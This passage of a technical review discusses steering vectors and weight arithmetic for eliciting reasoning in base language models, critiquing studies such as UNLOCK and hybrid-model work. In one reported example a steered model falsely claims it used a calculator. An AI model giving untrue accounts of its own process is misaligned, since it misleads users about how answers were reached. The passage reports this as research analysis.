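| General vector plus category vectors in random order | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Adding random vectors, or category vectors chosen at random, to the general vector barely improved the results. Adding the right category vector at the right time improved them by about seven points. This is good evidence that the category vectors do something specific and that their timing matters.

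But the general vector did more than all the category vectors together. To find out what it changed, Venhoff and colleagues had a language model compare 500 pairs of answers written with and without it. Without the vector, the base model tended to write sparse, numbered outlines and jump to formulas. With it, the model restated the problem, explained why each step made sense and checked intermediate results, in a conversational style like a tutorial. The researchers describe this as mostly a change of style.

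Some of the change looks like reasoning, though. Checking an intermediate result is one of the behaviours that the category vectors are supposed to control, while a friendly, explanatory tone is closer to personality. A single vector changed both and raised accuracy by 13 points, so we can't tell from these results which change was responsible. Moving that vector into another model would transfer the tone along with whatever improved the answers.

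The same problem arises with the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the preprint, its hybrid recovered 60.4 percent of the gap on MATH-500. About 61 percent of the steered tokens fell under "Problem Restatement", 35 percent under "Metacognitive Markers", which includes "Hmm", and only 4 percent under "Numeric Computation". This fits the idea that the base model could already do the calculations, but it's a stretch to call restating a question and saying "hmm" the mechanisms of reasoning.

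### Would a better prompt do the same job?

The 2026 hybrids and base models use the same plain question-and-answer prompt, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what the base models can do. In the preprint, where the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8 percent on GSM8K without any steering. In the 2026 version, the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent. The two tests may differ in other ways, but much of the 27.7-point gap would probably disappear if the prompt asked the base model to show its working.

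This would support the claim that the base model has the skills, but it would weaken the claim that the thinking model has to supply the timing, at least for school-level problems. On the competition problems in MATH-500, however, even with the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored only 63.4 percent, 23 points below QwQ.

The prompt is a bigger problem for the claim about distillation. A hybrid that starts at 69.5 percent and recovers 31.8 percent of the gap can reach at most about 79 percent, even if the thinking model gets every question right. That is well below what the smaller Qwen model scored with just a better prompt. So when the distilled hybrid failed on GSM8K problems, it was most likely because its vectors didn't bring out skills the base model had. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether distillation had taught the thinking model anything new.

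### Is the thinking model still doing the reasoning?

The thinking model processes the whole partial solution at every token, and its activations determine where and how to steer the base model. It could detect an error, for example, and trigger a checking vector at the right place. The base model would then carry out the check, but the thinking model would have done the hard part of identifying where a check was needed.

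The preprint replies that such a small set of vectors can't carry the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors themselves, but the sequence of choices among them can carry much more. The QwQ hybrid had ten categories and steered about 98 tokens per MATH-500 problem. Each choice among ten options can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 98 choices could carry over 300 bits, far more than a typical numerical answer needs. The models almost certainly don't use the categories as a code, since nothing in the training would lead them to, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out substantial help.

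*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) corrects a base model with tokens from a reasoning model rather than with vectors. The base model writes the answer, but where its predictions differ strongly from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model writes one token before the base model continues. In Qwen3-0.6B, about 8 percent of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement. These tokens tended to come early, often where the model was deciding how to approach the problem, and the base model was usually uncertain there. Replacing a small number of tokens closed much of the accuracy gap, and sometimes the combination did better than a reasoning model of the same size.

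These results also suggest that the base model can carry out most of a solution. However, they fit a less impressive explanation of the hybrid. The vectors may work because they push the base model towards the thinking model's tokens at a few important decision points, which is what the researchers trained them to do.

The best answer to this objection comes from experiments that used no thinking model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes training vectors at each layer of a model while keeping its other weights fixed. Training these vectors alone matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. The experiments covered a narrow range of training settings, and the result may not hold for other tasks or model sizes.

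The vectors in that study are the same at every token, so they can't encode when to check or backtrack. The timing has to come from the model's processing of the text. If adding these vectors is enough to produce the reasoning, then the base model already has much of the ability to time these steps as well as carry them out, and reinforcement learning may mostly make it more likely to use that ability. This inference goes further than Venhoff and colleagues' own conclusion.

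In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters, using reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. A Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters trained this way reached 91 percent on GSM8K. Thirteen numbers can't store a method for solving word problems, so the method must have been in the model already. On harder benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME, the researchers got 90 percent of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

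### What counts as already having a skill?

If steering brings out existing skills, it should work best on tasks a model can already do. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* using function vectors, which are steering vectors made by contrasting prompts with and without worked examples of a task. The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or past tense, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

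Steering worked better when the model already did the task well without examples or steering, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. The models differed most in naming the broader category a word belongs to, such as "fruit" for "apple". On that task, steering reached 90.2 percent accuracy in the Gemma base model and 8.5 percent in the Llama base model. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

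Part of this correlation is automatic, because Nadaf measured accuracy after steering rather than the improvement. If steering had done nothing, the correlation would have been perfect. But steering raised accuracy by an average of 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, so these models could do more than they showed when simply asked. The tasks have answers of a word or so, so we can't assume that a long chain of reasoning works the same way.

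In mathematics, researchers often look for hidden ability by letting a model try each problem many times. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Yue and colleagues in which thinking models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models caught up when k was large. A base model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Training could make that rare success reliable without adding any new skill.

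Whether a 2 percent success rate means the model "contains" the reasoning depends partly on how "contains" is defined. Some of those successes may also be lucky guesses, since the test checks only the final answer. The evidence is also mixed, as Hu and colleagues report a study in which models trained by reinforcement learning found solutions that their base models did not. To reconcile the two results, they suggest, based on experiments with artificial tasks, that reinforcement learning can combine basic skills into new solutions, but only if the model already has those skills.

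Base models may differ in whether they have those skills. All four ORZ models descend from Qwen2.5, so the 76 percent figure comes from a single family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama models needed training on written-out reasoning before they could learn much from reinforcement learning with scarce data or unreliable rewards. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement when it started from the ordinary instruction-trained Llama, and training on final answers alone did not fix this. A hybrid built on Llama might therefore have fewer reasoning skills to activate.

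### Does distillation really install new skills?

Venhoff and colleagues infer by elimination that the base models lack the reasoning behaviours that the distilled models use. The distilled and ORZ models reach similar accuracy at similar sizes, and the autoencoders find categories of similar quality in both, so the researchers attribute the difference to the category vectors.

The paper's second piece of evidence for this is that, during training, the vectors for the ORZ models became much better at predicting the thinking model's tokens than those for the distilled models. This result and the low recovery aren't independent, although the paper presents them that way. The hybrids use those same vectors, and we would expect vectors that fit badly to steer badly.

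The poor fit could also come from differences in writing style. The distilled models learned the phrasing of R1, a teacher from another model family, along with its reasoning. The training penalises the vectors for every token they fail to predict, whether the difference is a missing logical step or "Okay, so" in place of "First". There may be too few vectors to reproduce an unfamiliar way of writing.

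Other methods provide better evidence. Park and colleagues, as described by Hu and colleagues, traced which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) take part in reasoning. Many new heads became active after distillation or supervised fine-tuning, and far fewer after reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance.

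The contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also appears in image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors recovered most of what reinforcement learning had added. Small weight changes with the same number of trained parameters recovered more of the gains from supervised fine-tuning than the vectors did, but not more of the gains from reinforcement learning.

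So learning from examples seems to change a model in ways that a few vectors can't reproduce. But the larger change might still be mostly the model picking up the teacher's wording, since supervised fine-tuning trains it to match every word. To test this, researchers could train Qwen2.5-32B on text written by ORZ-32B, which descends from it, and build a hybrid from the result. If recovery stayed low, distillation itself would probably be the cause. If it rose towards the 94 percent that ORZ-32B reached on GSM8K, the cause would more likely be R1's unfamiliar way of writing.

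## Can a reasoning direction found in one model work in another?

Venhoff and colleagues trained each vector for their hybrids inside the base model it would steer. If a direction found in one model also worked in others, developers could find it once, perhaps in a small model, and reuse it. Several groups have moved vectors between models of different sizes and families, and the recipient models often solve more problems afterwards. But a recipient can improve for reasons that have little to do with the model the vector came from, so what we can conclude depends heavily on what we compare the results with.

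### Why a vector might survive the move

Researchers have to translate a vector before using it in another model because the two models can differ in their coordinates and in the length of their activations. The models may also have different numbers of layers, so it isn't obvious where to add the vector.

Translation would be easy if both models represented the same things and differed only in their coordinates. Suppose the first model is the two-number model from earlier, with the backtracking vector (3, 1), and the second has three numbers per activation. One passage produces the activation (1, 0) in the first model and (0, −1, 1) in the second. Another produces (0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). If a linear map connects the two models, these two passages determine it completely, and the backtracking vector becomes 3 × (0, −1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0, 1) = (1, −3, 4). Real activations are much longer and no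 linear map fits them exactly, so researchers run many texts through both models and look for the map with the smallest squared error.

One reason to expect such maps is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), the idea that large models may be converging on the same representations because they learn from vast amounts of data.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found some evidence that related models arrange their token vectors similarly. Within each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors for 20,000 tokens. Rotating a model's whole space leaves these cosines unchanged, so researchers can compare them across models with different coordinates and widths. In the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the cosines mostly correlated strongly between models of different sizes. In the larger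 Llama 3 models, the correlation was strong for the vectors that score possible next tokens but not for those that represent input tokens. The correlation was low in the Gemma 2 family.

They then fitted a linear map between two models' token vectors and applied it to steering vectors from the hidden layers. This let them steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. The vectors were for dispositions such as sycophancy, and the test was whether the model chose the answer that showed the disposition. This is closer to transferring a personality trait than a way of reasoning.

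### The UNLOCK algorithm

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of transfer with reasoning. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can carry this direction into another model. Their UNLOCK method uses a "locked" source model that doesn't show the capability, an "unlocked" source that does, and a locked target. The two sources can be the same model with different prompts, or a base model and its post-trained version (post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner).

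The first step is to run $n$ questions through both sources, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and average the differences:

$$v_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_{\text{unlocked}}(q_i) - h_{\text{locked}}(q_i)\right]$$

The researchers also tried replacing the average with the first principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most from question to question. Neither was consistently better.

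The second step is to fit the map. The locked source and the locked target process the same questions, which gives two tables of activations, $X_S$ and $X_T$, with one row per question. For each table, UNLOCK finds the $k$ directions that account for most of the activations and stores them as the columns of $V_S$ and $V_T$. It then looks for the $k \times k$ matrix that best turns one set of reduced activations into the other:

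$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W}\left\lVert X_S V_S W - X_T V_T \right\rVert_F^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it requires no gradient training. The translated vector is

$$v_T = V_T\,(W^{*})^{\top}\,V_S^{\top}\,v_S$$

Read from right to left, the formula reduces the source vector to $k$ numbers, converts them to the target's $k$ numbers, and expands those to the target's full width. UNLOCK fits the map to whole activations but applies it to a difference between activations. This is valid because the map is linear, so subtracting before or after mapping gives the same result.

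UNLOCK pairs layers by relative depth. If the source has $L_S$ layers and the target has $L_T$, then target layer $l_t$ gets its vector from source layer

$$l_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_S}{L_T}\, l_t \right\rfloor$$

with a minimum of 1. Layer 20 of a 40-layer target would use layer 16 of a 32-layer source.

Finally, UNLOCK adds the vector at every layer while the target generates text, without changing the length of the activation:

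$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \alpha\,\frac{v_T}{\lVert v_T\rVert}, \qquad h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\tilde{h}}{\lVert\tilde{h}\rVert}$$

So the vector changes only the activation's direction. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a common choice in these experiments, that direction changes by at most about 6 degrees at each layer.

### Getting a base model to show its working

In the first set of experiments, both sources were the same base model. One prompt asked it to reason step by step and the other just asked for the answer. The target then received the vector along with the plain prompt. These are the results on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, in percent correct:

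| Target | Source of the vector | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, steered | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |

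Steering raised the model's accuracy from 9.2 to 56.0 percent, but the same model reaches 64.4 percent when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. With the plain prompt, these models tend to answer without showing any working. Asked how many metres James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the unsteered Qwen1.5-14B wrote only "180". The steered model listed the quantities, multiplied 3 × 3 × 60 and got 540. On GSM8K, the vector mostly had the same effect as adding one sentence to the prompt, though it usually worked a little less well. OLMo-2-7B with a vector from the 1B model is an exception. On the harder MATH benchmark, the steered Qwen1.5-7B also did slightly better than the prompted one, at 20.1 against 17.9 percent.

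Gemma-2-2B barely improved either way. Its instruction-trained version scores 60.3 percent when asked to reason step by step, so the small base model probably had little step-by-step reasoning to bring out. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK, like a prompt, can only activate a capability the model already has.

The paper also reports that transfer from small models to large ones works better than the reverse. Across three benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B gained an average of 44.4 points from the 2B model's vector, while Gemma-2-2B gained only 1.6 from the 9B model's. The proposed explanation is that a large model contains most of a small model's mechanisms, so the small model's vector can activate them, but a small model may lack the mechanisms that a large model's vector would activate.

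The target model may explain this more than the direction of transfer does. Without any vector, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma-2-9B's average by 48.2 points and Gemma-2-2B's by only 2. A better test keeps the target the same and changes the source. In that test, the smaller source had a clear advantage on only one of three benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B scored 63.4 percent on GSM8K with the vector from the 1B model and 36.1 percent with the one from the 13B model. The scores were 15.1 and 14.3 percent on MATH, and 59.7 and 58.7 percent on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems.

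### How much comes from the source model?

UNLOCK's formulas raise a more basic doubt about how much the method transfers from the source model. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose $k$ separately for each pair of models and each benchmark by trying many values on held-out questions, and the best value was sometimes 1. When $k = 1$, $V_T$ is a single direction, the one that dominates the target's own activations, and the terms to its right in the formula for $v_T$ multiply out to one number. UNLOCK then scales the vector to a standard length, so the source determines only the vector's sign at each layer.

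One of the largest improvements in this setting was Gemma-2-9B's rise from 21.0 to 74.3 percent on SVAMP, with $k = 1$ and a map fitted to only four questions. The smaller Gemma model determined at most which way to push along a line that came from Gemma-2-9B itself, so this is hard to describe as transferring a reasoning direction. The run with OLMo-2-13B's vector that scored 36.1 percent on GSM8K also used $k = 1$.

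The source could matter more in other settings, where the best $k$ ranged up to 1,024. Values that high fit awkwardly with the idea that the capability needs only a few dimensions. The researchers have separate evidence for that idea, since the differences between the two sources varied mainly along about 4 to 12 directions, but the OLMo-2-7B run that beat the step-by-step prompt used $k = 1{,}024$.

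Performance was also sensitive to the settings, with good results in small, separate ranges, so not every push works. We would still want to see the same map tested with a random vector and with a vector for something unrelated to reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not report either control.

### Transferring the effects of mathematical training

The second, more ambitious set of experiments uses a base model as the locked source and its post-trained version as the unlocked source. Every model gets the step-by-step prompt, so the vector should contain something that the prompt alone doesn't bring out.

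In the best-known result, a vector from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base on AGIEval Math, a mathematics benchmark, from 61.1 to 71.3 percent. The post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 67.8 percent, so the vector from the smaller model seems to have improved accuracy more than training the larger one did.

But the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6 percent on the same test. It also beat the post-trained 14B model on the other three benchmarks, and on one of them the post-trained 14B model did worse than its own base model. That would be strange if the test measured what these models can normally do. The researchers left out the chat formatting that post-trained models expect and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, either of which could have hurt the 14B model. If we take the 4B model's score as the goal instead, the steered model recovered 70 percent of the gap:

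$$\frac{71.3 - 61.1}{75.6 - 61.1} \approx 0.70$$

The same improvement is 152 percent when measured against the post-trained 14B model. The steered model improved by ten points, but the claim that steering surpassed post-training depends on a doubtful baseline.

It was also the best case. For the 71.3 percent result, the researchers built the vector and map from a different set of mathematics problems and used the same settings on every benchmark. The same procedure gave these results on AGIEval Math when they moved vectors from smaller to larger models:

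| Base model steered | Size of source pair | Unsteered | Steered | Post-trained target | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4B | 61.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 152% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4B | 53.6 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | 52.2 | 55.5 | 65.7 | 24% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3B | 50.7 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 1% |

Qwen3-14B-Base reached only 64.1 percent on AGIEval Math when the researchers built the vector and map from a few of that benchmark's own questions. They suggest that having plenty of data helps transfer to larger models more than closely matching the task does.

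Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In one of the paper's examples of improved coherence, the task is to find the fourth root of 1,134,508,901 to the nearest integer. The unsteered model tries a series of values, narrows the root down to between 183 and 184, and then wrongly picks 183. The steered model writes that it used a calculator, which it didn't have, gives the root as 183.57 and rounds up to 184. The steered answer is correct, since the root is about 183.53, but the unsteered model showed more real work.

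Balasubramanian and colleagues measured accuracy, the length of answers, repetition and opening words. They did not measure tone or personality.

### The effect of opening words

Unsteered models started their answers in many ways, while steered models mostly opened with a few stock phrases, such as "To solve the" or "Step 1:". Balasubramanian and colleagues interpret this as sharpening, in which the vector concentrates the model's choices on promising lines of reasoning already available to it. Their interpretation is consistent with the evidence that base models already contain much of the reasoning.

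The opening words might also cause part of the improvement. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. No layers come after it, so the vector can act only by directly changing the probabilities of the next token. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.3 to 29.4 percent.

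The researchers then removed the vector and started the model's answer with "To" instead. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, which they estimated was about three quarters of the vector's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

A single word can matter this much because it shapes the rest of the answer. An answer that starts with "To" will probably continue with a plan, such as "To find the total, we add…". The first word doesn't explain everything, because vectors at every layer of the Qwen model together reached 42.9 percent. Still, a simple test for UNLOCK would be to give the unsteered Qwen3-14B-Base the opening words that steering favours and see how much of the ten-point improvement remains unexplained.

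### Copying vectors between sibling models

Closely related models may not need a map at all. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors on mathematics in one model and copied them unchanged into its siblings, which have the same width and depth. For example, Qwen2.5-7B has an instruction-trained sibling (Instruct) and one specialised for mathematics (Math). The researchers measured the result as a share of what the recipient gains from vectors trained for it:

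$$\frac{\text{accuracy with donor's vectors} - \text{accuracy without vectors}}{\text{accuracy with own vectors} - \text{accuracy without vectors}}$$

A score of 1 means the transferred vectors work as well as the recipient model's own, and a negative score means they harm its performance.

| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from Instruct | Vectors from Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
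| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Math | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | – | 0.28 | no model |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.74 | – | no model |

Thirteen of the fourteen transfers helped at least a little. Copying from a base model to its Instruct version always worked better than copying the other way. This may be because instruction training keeps most of the base model's directions and adds new ones, which vectors trained in the Instruct model may rely on.

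Vectors did not always transfer well between closely related models, though. The 7B Math model's vectors gave the base model 74 percent of its possible gain but made the Instruct model worse. Since these vectors can work partly by promoting words such as "To", some of the successful transfers may also reflect a shared tendency toward certain openings.

Sinii and colleagues measured only accuracy in mathematics, so we don't know whether the borrowed vectors made the Instruct models colder, wordier or otherwise different. Those models would have been good ones to test for changes in personality, since they already have an assistant's manner.

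### Moving directions between model families

Transfer between model families is a harder test because the models differ in architecture and training data. Balasubramanian and colleagues report three such transfers of step-by-step reasoning, all from Qwen1.5 models. On GSM8K, a vector from the 14B model raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 3.0 to 60.5 percent and OLMo-2-7B's from 10.0 to 51.6 percent. A vector from the 7B model raised Gemma-2-9B's score to 43.7 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step gives 66.6 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 53.8 percent for OLMo-2-7B.

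Gemma-2-9B did about as well with the larger Qwen model's vector as with one from its own family (60.1). The researchers see this as a sign that representations converge across families, but it could equally mean that the source doesn't matter much, as in the runs with $k = 1$. This is weak evidence for a universal reasoning direction, because the three transfers all came from one source family and a short prompt can produce the same behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the effects of mathematical training transfer between families.

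Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tested many more combinations: five teachers and four students, making 20 pairs, nearly all of them across families. For each pair, they fitted a linear map with an added constant,

$$h_{\text{student}} \approx W h_{\text{teacher}} + b$$

and judged the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the student's activations that the map predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that. At three quarters of the way through both models, the average on new questions was 0.34 for TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.26 for GSM8K. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations scored below zero, so the models do share some structure. Maps restricted to pure rotations did even worse, so the models aren't just rotated copies of each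 other.

Armstrong and colleagues then found questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student didn't. While the student answered, they blended the translated teacher activation into its own:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{student}}\rVert\,(W h_{\text{teacher}} + b)$$

On average, this corrected about a quarter of the student's mistakes on each benchmark. The share for individual pairs ranged from 14.0 to 50.0 percent on TruthfulQA and from 8.5 to 43.3 percent on GSM8K.

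These figures are generous because each is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, and they count wrong answers that became right but not right answers that became wrong. More importantly, the translated activation comes from the teacher working on the same question, so it can carry information about the answer, whereas a steering vector is the same for every question. The experiment shows that a linear map can carry useful information between model families, but not that it can carry a way of reasoning.

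Better-fitting maps also didn't lead to more corrections. The correlation between $R^2$ and the correction rate was −0.07. A map can reproduce most of an activation and still miss the part that affects the answer. Armstrong and colleagues scored only whether the output contained the right answer, so they have no data on tone.

Two other methods connect separate networks. Armstrong and colleagues describe model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trained linear layer, usually with a modest loss of performance. This shows that the late layers can use another network's activations after translation, but it tests whole activations rather than a direction for one behaviour. ExpertSteer, from 2025, is closer to UNLOCK. It takes steering signals from an outside expert model, but aligns the two models' spaces with an autoencoder instead of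 UNLOCK's linear map.

### Which layers correspond?

To use any of these methods, researchers must decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. The choice matters because a steering vector is usually specific to its layer. Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed its effect through the later layers. Within a few layers, the change in the activations was nearly at right angles to the vectors they had trained for those layers.

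Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, questioned the rule of matching layers by relative depth. Their method, MATCHA, learns the correspondence. Let the rows of $X$ be the source model's activations at each layer for a prompt. MATCHA computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(X W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde{X} = M X$$

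Each row of $Q$ is a learned vector for one target layer, and each row of $X W_K$ describes one source layer in $d$ numbers. Multiplying them gives a score for each pair of target and source layers, and the softmax turns each target layer's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each target layer gets its own mixture of source layers, and that mixture can change with the prompt. A linear map and a small network then convert the mixture into the target model's coordinates.

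Sudakov and colleagues compared methods on 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. One measure was how often the predicted activation was closer to the target model's real activation for that prompt than to its activations for other prompts. For transfer from smaller to larger models, MATCHA succeeded 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.6 percent for the same system with layers fixed by relative depth. The advantage was largest between models from different families.

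The learned matches roughly paired early layers with early layers and late with late, so relative depth is a reasonable first guess. But each target layer drew on a band of source layers, and restricting it to one made the predictions clearly worse. Pairs that included Gemma were the hardest to align, which fits the unusual token geometry that Lee, Weber and colleagues found in Gemma 2. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) chose layers separately for each model when transferring safety-related directions, and paired layer 26 of a 32-layer Llama with layer 78 of an 80-layer one.

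Better alignment made less difference in practical use. Sudakov and colleagues trained a probe to detect hallucinated answers in one model, then applied it to translated activations from another. They measured how often the probe ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a correct one, where chance is 50 percent. From smaller to larger models, the score was 69.3 percent with MATCHA and 66.4 percent with relative depth. From larger to smaller, MATCHA scored 65.8 percent and relative depth 65.4 percent. Learned matching also improved the transfer of a safety-related steering vector. They did not transfer a reasoning vector or measure tone, so we don't yet know whether UNLOCK would do better with learned layer matching.

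### Would the recipient's tone change too?

There is reason to expect a transferred reasoning direction to carry personality with it. If the direction is computed from the difference between a base model and an assistant, it includes everything that post-training changed, such as politeness, formatting and confidence. Linear maps between models can also carry dispositions, as the sycophancy vectors in Llama 3 suggest.

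UNLOCK sometimes changed things unrelated to reasoning. The number of dimensions in its map, $k$, affected how the model wrote its answers as well as how accurate they were. With $k$ at 256 or 512, Qwen1.5-14B answered some English questions in Chinese, though the answers in the published examples are correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a map with too many dimensions picks up accidental details of the texts used to fit it. With very small $k$, the model wrote little more than a bare equation.

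The texts used to fit the map matter too. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps to 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K and tested them on the other benchmark. All 20 pairs failed in both directions. The average $R^2$ was −3.83 from TruthfulQA to GSM8K and −1.73 from GSM8K to TruthfulQA.

They call this a double dissociation and conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate subspaces. But a double dissociation requires changing one ability while the other stays the same, and they didn't do that. A simpler explanation is that 200 similar questions are too few to determine a map with millions of entries, so the map fails on questions unlike them.

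A map fitted only to mathematics problems may be poor at translating warmth or humour from one model to another. If a researcher used such a map to transfer a reasoning vector and the recipient's tone stayed the same, that wouldn't show that reasoning and personality are separate in either model, because the map might have lost the part of the vector that affects tone. A fairer test would fit the map to varied conversations, check that it can carry a known warmth vector, then transfer the reasoning vector and score the recipient's tone on non-mathematical tasks.

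## Can reasoning or personality be moved by adding weight differences?

Methods like UNLOCK have to translate a vector before another model can use it, and the translation can lose some of the vector's information. Adding weight differences needs no translation, and the result is an ordinary model that needs no steering while it generates text. However, it only works between closely related models. Researchers have used it to change personality traits quite reliably, but the evidence that it can move reasoning is weaker.

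### How weight arithmetic works

Suppose a model has only two weights, (2, 1), and training it to solve equations changes them to (2.5, 0.6). The weight difference is (0.5, −0.4). Training another copy of the original model to write Korean changes its weights to (2.1, 1.3). Adding the difference to the Korean model's weights gives (2.6, 0.9), and adding half of it gives (2.35, 1.1). Researchers hope the resulting model can both solve equations and write Korean without further training.

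The models need a common ancestor as well as matching shapes, because weights in the same position can have different functions in unrelated models. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by each of two input weights, multiply each result by the corresponding output weight, and add the products. With input weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 1), an input of 1 gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order has input weights (2, 1) and output weights (1, 3), and it gives the same output as the first for every input.

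Suppose training changes the first network's output weights to (4, 1), so that it gives 6. Adding the difference, (1, 0), to the second network gives output weights of (2, 3) and a result of 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The change went to the wrong unit and had twice the intended effect. Two copies of one model start with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes them too little to alter that order.

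### Subtracting a sibling trained on worked answers

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning. They took two public Qwen2.5 models with the same starting point. One had learned from the worked answers in GSM8K's training set through supervised fine-tuning. The other had trained on the same problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's:

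$$v_{\text{reason}} = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

The idea is that whatever both models learned from the data cancels out. Zbeeb and colleagues then added the vector at full strength to the ordinary instruction-trained Qwen2.5, at two sizes. They tested the result with and without the prompt "Think step by step" on mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval and its stricter version, HumanEval+), science questions (SciQ) and a set of difficult logic and tracking tasks (BigBenchHard). These are the scores in percent:

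| Benchmark | 1.5B, unchanged | 1.5B, vector | 1.5B, vector and prompt | 7B, unchanged | 7B, vector | 7B, vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

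The paper's main GSM8K result, a gain of 4.9 points, compares a model with both the vector and the prompt to one with neither. The vector alone added 2.6 points. The paper gives no result for the unchanged model with the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the other 2.3 points the prompt would have added without the vector.

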